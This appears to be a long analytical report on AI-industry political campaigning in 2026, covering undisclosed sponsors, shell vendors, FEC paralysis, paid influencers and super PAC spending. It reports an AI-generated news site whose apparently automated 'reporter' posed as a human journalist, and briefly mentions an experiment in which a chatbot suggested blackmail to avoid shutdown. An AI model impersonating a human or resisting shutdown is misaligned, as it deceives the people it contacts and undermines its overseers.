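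A rule covering this case would have to require the sponsor's name on the request itself. Members of the Public Relations Society of America already have this duty under its code, so any member who worked on the March emails had an obligation beyond state law.

OpenAI later moved the campaign from the ballot to the legislature. On August 28 it wrote to Newsom to support SB 1119, a bill by Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on children and companion chatbots. The bill contained much of what the January measure had proposed, including age checks, independent audits, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising. O'Leary signed this letter as well, under OpenAI's own name.

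The March emails should have disclosed who was behind them, as this letter did. OpenAI (2026) praised the authors for preserving "responsible uses of memory", meaning a chatbot's ability to retain information about its user. It argued that memory helps a chatbot recognize worrying patterns and support learning. That may be true, but memory is also a feature of ChatGPT for Teens, an OpenAI product that the letter describes at length. Newsom knew who was writing, so he could take that into account.

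### Two new companies in Delaware

Super PACs must name their donors, but they can still conceal who does their work. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center accused two super PACs in the Leading the Future network of concealing this. The network had by then raised over $125 million, according to the center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). The figures below come from the center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*.

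| Super PAC | Company it paid | Amount | Share of its reported spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | over $6.4 million | 96.8% |
| American Mission | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC | over $4.1 million | 94.4% |

Lantern and Summit Ridge registered in Delaware on the same day in 2025, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on advertisements. Birnbaum reported that both companies gave mail centers as their official addresses.

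A committee does not normally have to report whom its vendors pay. If a super PAC hires an established agency to make a commercial, it reports the agency's fee and can leave out the camera crew. The FEC took this approach in 1983, when it told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign to report only its payments to its media consultants, a separate company that dealt with the campaign at arm's length and could take other clients. But if a vendor merely passes the money along, the committee must name the subvendors, the firms that did the work, and report what they were paid for.

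The complaint therefore depends on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge are working businesses. Campaign Legal Center says they appear to exist only on paper, and that companies so new could hardly have supplied the wide range of services the super PACs reported buying. It infers that more established vendors did the work.

The case is strong but circumstantial. A consultant can set up a company for one election, hire staff and do the work, though that is harder to believe of two companies that appeared on the same day and each took nearly all of a super PAC's money. Still, the center's published accounts don't name any hidden vendors, and an investigator would probably need the companies' bank records to settle the matter. The super PACs may answer the complaint before the commission votes on it, but the commission keeps their answers confidential until it closes the case.

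The center can only guess at the motive. Vendors may have feared bad publicity for working against AI regulation, particularly after Leading the Future attacked Bores. They may also have feared losing other clients, since politicians often expect consultants to work for only one party and the network supports candidates from both. Defenders of the super PACs could argue that secrecy protects these vendors from boycotts, much as it protects unpopular donors. That argument would carry some weight if the vendors faced threats, but much less if they only want to hide the work from their other clients.

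Secrecy about vendors also makes illegal coordination with a candidate harder to detect, because outsiders usually look for shared vendors by comparing the group's spending reports with the candidate's. If Think Big's reports list only Lantern, nobody can tell from them whether the agency that made an advertisement also works for the candidate it praises. There is no evidence that this happened.

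Other campaigners have used similar arrangements for reasons unrelated to AI. Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint against Lead Left PAC, which spent over $2.4 million on advertisements targeting candidates in Democratic primaries. The PAC may have Republican backing, according to media reports the center cites. The center also filed a complaint against Brandon Herrera, a congressional candidate in Texas. His 2026 campaign reported that over 99% of its spending went to an entity that does not appear in corporate records anywhere in the country.

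California's Political Reform Act requires committees to report payments of $500 or more that their contractors make on their behalf, apart from overhead, whether or not the contractor is a shell. This makes it harder for committees to hide spending through shell vendors. Under a similar federal rule, the FEC would not have to decide which companies are genuine, but small campaigns would have more paperwork.

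The complaint includes sums only up to spring 2026. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on that year's primaries. The amount that went through the two Delaware companies may therefore have grown a good deal after the center filed its complaint.

### Nineteen months without a quorum

The FEC could not act on the complaint when it arrived. It needs four of its six commissioners to open an investigation or impose a fine, and it had lost its quorum on May 1, 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and Trump fired a Democratic one. Another Republican left that autumn, leaving two commissioners, both Democrats.

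The FEC's staff kept reviewing campaign finance reports, accepting complaints and recommending which ones the commission should pursue, according to *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* (Broussard, 2026). Public Citizen's *FEC Shutdown Nears One-Year Mark With No Quorum, No Consequences* was therefore wrong to say that the agency had closed in October 2025 and was still closed the following spring. The closure notice it quoted was probably about that autumn's government shutdown.

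But Public Citizen was right that violators faced no penalties. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* reported in spring 2026 that the commission had imposed no fines that fiscal year, compared with about $3.6 million in 2022.

Estimates of the backlog differ. NOTUS counted at least 195 enforcement matters in early March 2026, while Public Citizen said the backlog had doubled in a year, from 154 to 307. Both cited Broussard, so they may have been counting different things. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by December the backlog exceeded 300 cases, nearly a third of which were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

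Trump had nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, but a Senate committee did not approve them until December 1. The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of December 7, and Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, expected it to confirm them. Issue One treated the FEC's quorum as restored in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a statement released before the vote.

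With only four commissioners, two from each party, a single dissent would block an investigation. The commission has deadlocked over this issue before. In 2020 Campaign Legal Center accused Trump's reelection campaign of hiding nearly $170 million in spending behind companies that included American Made Media Consultants. The commissioners split over the complaint in 2022 and took no action.

Former officials disagree about how much a missing quorum encourages misconduct. Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic commissioner whom Trump fired, told NOTUS that the dysfunction "makes following the law optional". Brad Smith, a former Republican chair, replied that no decent lawyer would tell a client to break the law because the FEC had no quorum. Smith's point is strongest for new violations, because the commission could still penalize a super PAC in 2030 for something it did in 2026, and a cautious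 lawyer would not assume that it will still lack a quorum then. But even a full commission can deadlock, and a campaigner who expects it to do so has little to fear from it.

A complainant can also go to court. Tom Moore, a former FEC staff member, told NOTUS that Congress created this right "precisely for moments like this one". This is slow because a complainant must first sue the commission for failing to act, and can sue the super PAC only if the commission then ignores the court's ruling. A decision on Think Big and American Mission could set a useful rule for 2028, but it would come too late for voters in 2026.

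### Nonprofits that need not name their donors

Even a fully staffed FEC could do little to identify donors to the two camps' nonprofits, because 501(c)(4) groups do not have to name their general donors. Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future that has bought advertisements and paid online creators, is a 501(c)(4). So is Public First Action, on the pro-regulation side.

The public knows somewhat more about who funds Public First Action, but only because Anthropic announced its own gifts. Other large donors could stay anonymous. Anthropic's announcements also don't show what share of the group's budget it provides, so readers can't judge whether the group could keep operating if it disagreed with Anthropic and lost that funding.

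On the other side, federal filings name the donors to Leading the Future's super PAC. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI says that they acted in a personal capacity and that the company neither directs the network nor has any visibility into its operations. The federal filings do not cover gifts made directly to Build American AI.

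Both nonprofits could publish their donors voluntarily. Common Sense Media's institute, which tests AI products for children, lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its funders and acknowledges that some funders make products it tests. It says it alone controls its results. Readers who doubt this still know which results to check most carefully. An advocacy group that wanted to protect small donors from harassment could name only its largest donors.

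Issue One wants Congress to make political advertisers disclose their donors before Election Day and to apply the same rules to online and television advertisements. Depending on how Congress defined a political advertiser, these rules could still miss much of Build American AI's advertising, which is about legislation, because Congress votes on bills all year.

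## Paid influencers, automated news sites and anonymous accounts

In 2026 the nonprofit Build American AI hired social media creators to promote its views, and some of their followers had no way of knowing that it had hired them. Publishing the names of its donors would help only viewers who knew that it had paid for the message. Groups that want regulation pay creators too. Investigators have also connected Build American AI's political network to a machine-written news site and to anonymous accounts on X.

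### When paid advocacy becomes astroturfing

A campaign is astroturfing if it misleads its audience about whose view they are hearing. People often use the word for any paid advocacy, but most paid advocacy deceives nobody. A shoe company that pays a marathon runner to praise its shoes, and says so, is sponsoring her. A nurses' union that buses its members to a hearing is organizing people who already agree. An agency that fills the hearing with actors in nurses' uniforms is astroturfing, because the legislators think they are listening to nurses. The fake public comments on net neutrality, many of them filed under real people's names, were clearly astroturfing too.

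Build American AI's list of supporters is harder to judge. The group claims more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on Google and Meta advertisements to recruit them, about a dollar each. Charities and political campaigns often recruit this way. If the ads explained what people were joining, the names represent real opinions, and only the word "grassroots" is misleading. If people clicked on something vague about American jobs, a senator who hears that half a million voters want preemption is being misinformed.

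### Build American AI's creators

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, discovered the creator campaign when the marketing agency SM4 invited her to join it. Other creators who had received similar offers confirmed the details. Her May 2026 WIRED article, *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, describes two phases of the campaign.

In the first phase, lifestyle influencers praised American AI and innovation. On April 1, for example, Melissa Strahle told her 1.4 million Instagram followers that AI let her focus on what mattered most and that the country should invest in American-made AI. She labeled the video an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it.

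The second phase was about China. Agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video, and an SM4 staff member said the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". Creators could mention this while cooking or looking after their children, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

One of the sample messages began, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", and said that a Chinese victory could mean China getting personal data from "me and my kids" and taking American jobs. The opening would be literally true if a creator had learned this from the script, but followers would think she had found it and become worried on her own. An "ad" label only partly corrects this, because followers still wouldn't know that the message came from a group funded by AI investors.

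The sample also did not mention the sponsor's policy goal. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told WIRED that the network was building support for "a national regulatory framework". A follower who agreed that America should beat China would not have learned from it that the sponsor also wanted to override state AI laws.

Hunt defended the campaign as part of an "all-of-the-above communications strategy" and accused "dark money doomer groups" of spending millions on misinformation. "Doomer" is a mocking name for people who fear AI could cause a catastrophe. He did not explain why Strahle's label omitted the funder.

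Critics also exaggerated. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) condemned "undisclosed influencer ads", although Strahle had disclosed that hers was an ad. The title also named OpenAI as a funder, but OpenAI told WIRED that it had "not provided funding or any other support" to Leading the Future or Build American AI. The known money linked to OpenAI came from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife.

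### Which rules reach a paid political post

Strahle's post probably broke no federal law. The Federal Election Commission requires disclaimers on many online election advertisements. Since 2023 its rules have covered messages that someone pays to place on another person's website, app or advertising platform. A super PAC that pays Instagram to show voters an attack on a candidate must therefore say in the ad that it paid. If the super PAC pays a creator to make the same attack on her own account, the commission has not required a disclaimer on her post. In 2022 it considered broader wording about paid promotion but left it out of the rules. The super PAC must still report the payment, though its report may show only an agency's fee. These requirements don't address posts that never mention a candidate.

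The Federal Trade Commission is stricter about products. Under its endorsement guidelines, a creator whom OpenAI pays to recommend ChatGPT must clearly disclose the payment. But these guidelines are based on a law against commercial deception, and a video in favor of "American-made AI" names no product and is sponsored by an advocacy group. The commission could argue that praising American AI helps sell the products of the group's donors, but a court would probably treat the video as political speech. Federal lobbying law does not require the creator to disclose the payment either.

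A California rule fits paid creators much better. When a committee pays someone to post for or against a candidate or ballot measure, the post must disclose the payment and name the committee. The rule does not cover posts about bills.

The platforms' policies are sometimes stricter than the law. Instagram tells creators to tag the business partner behind a paid post, which would have given Strahle's followers a name to look up. TikTok has long banned paid political posts by creators, but it has to decide whether a post in which a mother worries about China counts as political. Neither company has much reason to look closely at a video that no one has reported.

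### Tracked links and conservative influencers

In January 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) described suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Similar wording is weak evidence of payment, since political allies repeat each other's talking points without being paid.

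Better evidence came in November from *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an article in Model Republic, which is published by the Midas Project, the watchdog that Johnston runs. It found that more than 80 influencers on X had shared links that passed through a tracking address before reaching the article they were promoting. The address carried a code for the creator and the campaign, and many of the final links named Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm, as the source of the visit. Under an archived version of the firm's contract, creators earn fees for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups.

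These links formed at least two dozen campaigns about AI, and most of the posts showed no sign of payment. Some of the articles also looked paid for. The site Trending Politics filed four of the five it published as sponsored. Urban Legend declined to comment.

The tracking links are good evidence that the influencers were working with Urban Legend, but they don't reveal its clients. One post was labeled an ad and mentioned Build American AI. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, for instance by praising chip sales to China, but Nvidia could benefit without paying for them. Some attacked both OpenAI and Anthropic for being "woke", which OpenAI's allies would be unlikely to pay for. Three of the promoted articles even urged caution about AI.

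Model Republic said only that the influencers had "likely" been paid. The headline of Radauskas (2026), *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, drops the word "likely".

### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a reporter named Michael Chen, who wanted a comment for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen had already chosen a loaded headline, offered only a written interview, and wrote from a generic email address. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston, who could find no trace of a Michael Chen connected with the site.

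In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston concluded that Chen was almost certainly software. Johnston is not a neutral investigator. OpenAI had subpoenaed the Midas Project and Encode the year before, and he says that an anonymous account tied to the same political network had been attacking him. But others could check much of his evidence on the site's public pages.

Acutus launched on December 29, 2025, and published 94 articles in less than four months. It promised "independent reporting" but listed no editors and ran its articles without bylines. Johnston ran all 94 through Pangram, a program that uses patterns in wording to estimate whether a text is AI-generated. Pangram classified 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and the other three articles as human-written.

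Those percentages are less certain than they appear. Detectors sometimes flag human prose, and "partly" could describe anything from a light edit to several machine-written paragraphs. Pangram's maker claims that its false-positive rate is near zero, and Johnston finds the claim credible. An email is also a short sample for judging whether Michael Chen is a real person.

The site's code is stronger evidence. It included parts of the private page where the operators made articles, with a box for "AI Background Context" and a button marked "Generate Story Draft". Other fields referred to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent". A public database recorded how an automated reviewer had checked each story. The operators typically worked through the problems it flagged in 44 seconds and published 10 seconds later. The reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 stories as needing revision, but the operators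 still published them.

The code and the detector together leave little doubt that Acutus produced most of its articles by machine. It is reasonable to infer from the same code that a bot wrote Chen's email, though a person could have pasted in the text and sent it. Either way, people who answered these emails were deceived. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote on LinkedIn that he had shared his thoughts with a production of "independent journalists".

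It is harder to say who was behind the site. Johnston's chain runs from Acutus to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm in New Hampshire, then to the consultancy Targeted Victory, and finally to Leading the Future. Some of its links are much better documented than others:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Novus ran Acutus | Its president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or shared two of the only four X posts linking to the site; one article quoted him, and at least two favored Novus clients | Inferred |
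| Novus worked for Targeted Victory | Novus listed it as a client | Documented, but not what the work was |
| Targeted Victory is close to Leading the Future | Its chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC | Documented |
| A Leading the Future vendor used Acutus | Leading the Future's own statement | Admitted, without naming the vendor |
| Leading the Future knew about it | The links above | Inferred by critics, denied by Leading the Future |

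After Johnston published his findings, Leading the Future wrote on X, "We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article." In the statement, which Obsolete reproduces, the super PAC said that a third-party vendor appeared to have used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract. The connection is therefore more than an overlap in client lists, but this doesn't show that the super PAC ordered any articles. Outsiders can't test its claim of ignorance without knowing who the vendor was and what it was hired to do.

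The connection to OpenAI is weaker still. It consists mainly of Brockman's donations to Leading the Future, and Landymore called it "circumstantial" in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article, *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, omits this caveat. Only about 15% of Acutus's articles were about AI. Others favored drug companies, the crypto industry, real estate groups and Republican Senate candidates, which makes Acutus look more like a service for a public relations firm's various clients than a project of the AI industry.

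Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* notes that Acutus had almost no traffic and has published nothing since it was exposed. But a news site can do harm without readers. One Acutus article was about John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks. That remark was legitimate to report. But Acutus also asked the clients of Sherman's unrelated video business whether they would keep working with him, and it reported that one had privately said it no longer did. Those clients had no reason to suspect that the questions might come from a machine working for a public relations firm.

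### The anonymous accounts

Later in 2026, Lorenz and Johnston together investigated two anonymous X accounts that appeared to oppose each other. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as someone who does. Lorenz and Johnston linked both accounts to Build American AI, according to Obsolete.

John Doomer's posts were often menacing. One showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", two weeks before someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Others claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog the cooling systems of their data centers. After the attack, OpenAI's Chris Lehane and other industry figures blamed the inflammatory rhetoric of "doomers".

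If people working for the industry wrote John Doomer's posts, they did something worse than hide a sponsor, because they falsely attributed violent words to their opponents. One possible defense, suggested by the lint, is that the account was a parody. Parody is an old and respectable form of political speech, but it depends on readers recognizing it, and a picture of a rifle is not obviously a joke. Nothing in these reports of the investigation suggests that Altman's attacker saw the posts.

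The accusation is stronger in some retellings than in others. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says in its headline and text that the super PAC funded the accounts. But its summary of Lorenz and Johnston's findings says only that the accounts were "tied to people connected to" the super PAC, which would also be true if an employee ran them as a private hobby. It adds that almost everyone who amplified the content was affiliated with Leading the Future, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto, and it also names OpenAI's Jason Kwon. Sharing a post shows approval, or at least amusement, but does not show that the sharer wrote it. Payment records or instructions from a manager would settle the question, and neither retelling cites any.

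Bots are harder still to attribute. Johnston also documented sexualized fake accounts boosting posts by groups that Leading the Future backs. Anyone can buy that kind of engagement, and some bots promote strangers' posts just to look human. In Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, he traced a much larger network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. The network promoted Nvidia and attacked limits on chip exports. Tracing it to an operator does not show who paid for it, and Nvidia's interest in the message does not prove that Nvidia did.

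Opponents of the industry have used fake identities too. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network originating in China that secretly campaigned against new American data centers. OpenAI needs those data centers, so it had an interest in publicizing the campaign, but it could also see the network's ChatGPT accounts, which outsiders could not. The findings do not discredit the many Americans who oppose data centers under their own names.

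### Creators paid by safety groups

The pro-regulation side turned to creators because few people were watching its own videos. The YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

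The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media program, and the program's application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. Hunt's claim that such groups have spent "millions" is therefore plausible for the movement as a whole. He gave WIRED no examples of the misinformation he said they were spreading.

The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of what they post must be about AI's impact on society. This is considerable control over someone's channel, but the rule doesn't require fellows to reach a particular conclusion, and they can meet it with videos about jobs. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, mostly discusses AI and work.

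ControlAI's sponsorship of SciShow evidently did not buy the opinion of Hank Green, the show's best-known presenter. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his own channel that included critics of AI hype. But SciShow's viewers come for science and may assume that its presenters chose an alarming topic because the evidence justified it. They have more reason to rely on the show's judgment than a lifestyle influencer's followers have to rely on hers, so a misleading sponsored episode could do more damage.

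Accuracy is a problem here too. One of ControlAI's collaborations was called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The word "could" keeps the title from being false, but the title exaggerates how much a viewer can do about human extinction in 17 seconds. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, gave another example at a Frame event. His video covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He said it flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and then it got 10 million views. The paper did describe models taking actions that would have led to a death, but the scenario was invented, and the word "murder" does not convey that. The Inquirer does not say that anyone sponsored this video, so it is better evidence of how people in the movement promote their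 work than of what sponsors pay for.

| Campaign | Disclosure | Control over content | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI's creators | At least one post had an "ad" label without the funder's name | Sample lines and a set theme | China does compete with the US in AI; the threat to family data and jobs is a forecast without evidence |
| Urban Legend's influencers (clients mostly unknown) | Mostly none | Fees for sending readers to chosen articles | Varies by article |
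| ControlAI's sponsored videos | Sponsor and Green acknowledge the payment; labels on each video unreported | Sponsor's role in scripts unreported | At least one sensational title |
| Future of Life Institute's fund | Program is public; labels unreported | Projects must concern AI safety | Varies by project |
| Frame Fellowship | Program is public; labels unreported | 60% of posts on AI and society for eight weeks | Varies by creator |

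On this evidence, the safety groups have been more open about paying creators, but both sides have used frightening messages they cannot fully support. The comparison is not quite fair to the industry. Most of the detailed evidence about its creators comes from investigators who follow tracking links and read source code, and the Midas Project chooses AI companies as its targets. The Inquirer's article, by contrast, relies largely on what safety advocates chose to tell a reporter. Checking the labels on all 30 of the Future of Life Institute's projects might reveal omissions like Strahle's.

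## Super PAC spending for and against candidates

Leading the Future, the network behind Build American AI, also spends directly on elections, as does its pro-regulation rival, Public First. Super PACs have to report this spending, so outsiders can follow it much more closely than the payments to creators.

### How a single-issue network is meant to work

No industry can afford to fight the elections of all 535 voting members of Congress over one bill. A single-issue network therefore tries to influence most members without spending on their races. It raises a very large fund, makes sure politicians hear about it, attacks a few visible opponents, and gives money to allies in both parties, many of whom would have won anyway. Other members can then work out what might happen to them if they vote against the sponsor. Sledge traces this model to Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which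 spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections.

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said super PAC spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". He said Leading the Future signals that legislators who regulate AI without the industry's input will become targets, while Public First signals that those legislators can count on its support.

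Leading the Future describes its aims more mildly, telling the Associated Press that it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

### The networks and their money

Both networks have one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, because praise that helps a candidate in a Republican primary could ruin a candidate in a Democratic one. The sums below come mainly from Koltai's (2026) *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for Bellingcat, which specializes in research from public records.

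| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Parent organization | A super PAC, which must name its donors | Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), which need not |
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, its two founders, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Known funding | $125 million | $40 million from Anthropic |
| Democratic arm | Think Big: $20 million from the parent | Jobs and Democracy PAC: $15.4 million from the parent |
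| Republican arm | American Mission: $20 million from the parent | Defending Our Values PAC: $7.9 million from the parent |

Public First also has a bipartisan super PAC, which had passed another $4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the bipartisan super PAC $1 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave it more than $2 million in total. Some OpenAI staff may therefore have paid to oppose the network that OpenAI's president funds.

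Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by late October, but $40 million of that went to its two arms, so adding it to the arms' own spending would count the same money twice. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network had spent $28.4 million on races by mid-October. The network had received no new donations from July to September, and Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million gift. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that more than $30 million has passed through new Delaware companies like those in Campaign Legal Center's complaint.

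Anthropic's role is less clear. Sledge reports that the company gave millions to Public First's nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections. If the condition covers all $40 million, the $24.3 million that the nonprofit sent to its super PACs came from other donors. If it covers only some of the money, Anthropic may have paid for election advertising. Either way, the condition has a limited effect, because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on elections.

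Leading the Future raised more money than its opponents but was slower to spend it. By late June, groups favoring AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on 2026 races, compared with $22 million by groups such as Leading the Future, according to Rogelberg. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million in the bank at the end of that month. Under its model, that money could influence legislators before it was spent, because they might worry about how it would be used.

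Several smaller committees also spent money. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organizers founded with money from technology workers, opposed candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, campaigned mainly for AI regulation.

Meta belongs to neither network. It finances its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California, and has concentrated on state elections. National totals usually leave that money out. For instance, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) puts AI committees' spending at $55.5 million by mid-August, but that figure covers only federal races.

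### The contest in New York's 12th District

In October 2025 Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, entered the Democratic primary to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler in the 12th District, which covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary was likely to decide who represented it, as Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) explains. A victory would have put the sponsor of a state AI law in Congress, which was considering whether to override such laws.

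Leading the Future attacked him through Think Big, arguing in an early advertisement that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". The forecast was debatable, but viewers could tell what the sponsor wanted.

The attacks then turned to Bores's past work for Palantir, a data company whose customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. In January Think Big spent $326,000 on an advertisement stating that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE", according to City & State (2026). His campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter calling such statements "false and defamatory", and Think Big refused to back down. Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* quotes another line, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech".

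Part of the attack was fair. Palantir was already working with ICE when Bores joined, and, as City & State also reported, people had publicly raised concerns about the contract for two years before he left. A voter who cares about deportations could reasonably ask why he stayed. But "building and selling" describes his own work, so Think Big would need evidence that he worked on ICE's software himself, not just for a company that sold it. Fortune (2025) describes his jobs there as data scientist and business lead for federal civilian work, which doesn't settle the question. The present tense in "is powered by" is misleading because he had left during Trump's first term. His campaign says he left because Palantir would not keep its software away from the branch of ICE that handles deportations, which is nearly the opposite of what the advertisement implied.

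Two current and three former Palantir employees told Fast Company that Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores was opportunistic, and some of them thought it misrepresented his record (*A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*). Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's donors, so it is hard to believe that the network objected to people working at the company.

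Bores soon had more AI money behind him than against him. News reports give totals from $21.3 million to nearly $30 million, and most of the difference depends on which groups they count:

- The fullest count of AI money is $27.41 million, made up of $19.26 million from groups supporting Bores and $8.15 million from Leading the Future. It comes from FEC data in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.
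- Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two main networks, so it leaves out Larsen, who had pledged $3.5 million of his own.
- If Leading the Future spent $8.15 million of Sledge's total, Public First spent about $13.2 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Public First's share at about $15 million, perhaps because the figure includes an allied committee.
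- Particle News reported nearly $30 million from roughly six super PACs before the vote. That is more than the AI groups had spent even by the end, so it probably includes committees backing other candidates.

On June 23 Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won with 39.1% of the vote to 35% for Bores, whom Leading the Future had opposed. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the AI law that Bores helped write, and he supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of them.

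Nobody can say whether the attacks hurt Bores, or how much. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved. A month before the vote, *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026) suggested that the attacks might be his greatest asset, because they had brought him national attention and endorsements. But little-known candidates often rise in the polls once they start campaigning, and the $19 million spent in his support presumably helped. Lasher also had advantages, including $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and Rogelberg reports that observers expected him to win.

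### Advertisements that never mention AI

As in New York, the ads in other states were often about subjects other than AI. NBC News reported in February that both networks were running ads in the Texas and North Carolina primaries that did not mention AI. In Oregon, the AI industry paid for an ad that praised Representative Val Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma", according to ArcaMax.

Koltai's investigation, which Bellingcat published the day before the November election, examined more than 300 online video campaigns for or against congressional candidates. Koltai found examples in Google's public archive of political advertising and used FEC filings to trace the committees' money to its source. Many of the advertisements did not mention AI, and two affiliated committees financed by Leading the Future, Think Big and American Mission, sometimes sent opposite messages. Think Big told Utah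 voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission promoted a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior".

Public First's committees did the same. Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred in Texas, and Defending Our Values supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz there. Their advertisements took opposite attitudes to Trump and did not mention AI.

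A network might discuss AI more in its mailings or on television than in its online videos. Counting campaigns also gives a small experiment with a few hundred views the same weight as a video that millions of people saw. The examples still show that both camps ran campaigns that did not mention AI.

It is harder to judge whether such an advertisement is deceptive. Suppose a plumbers' association wants to remove a city councillor because she voted to let homeowners do their own repairs. Its polling shows that voters don't care about plumbing, so it mails them leaflets about her poor record on parks. Every statement in the leaflets is true, and the association's name is at the bottom.

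The association can say that it has lied to no one. Voters who care about parks learned something relevant, and her record on parks is just as bad whatever the plumbers' motives. Campaigners of all kinds choose the argument most likely to persuade. Opposite messages in two districts can also both be accurate, since McAdams may have fought Trump's movement and Gober may belong to it.

However, readers usually assume that people who pay for a leaflet about parks care about parks. If the leaflet names a plumbers' association as its funder, readers can at least wonder why plumbers are interested. The names "Think Big" and "Jobs and Democracy PAC" don't indicate what interest the funders have.

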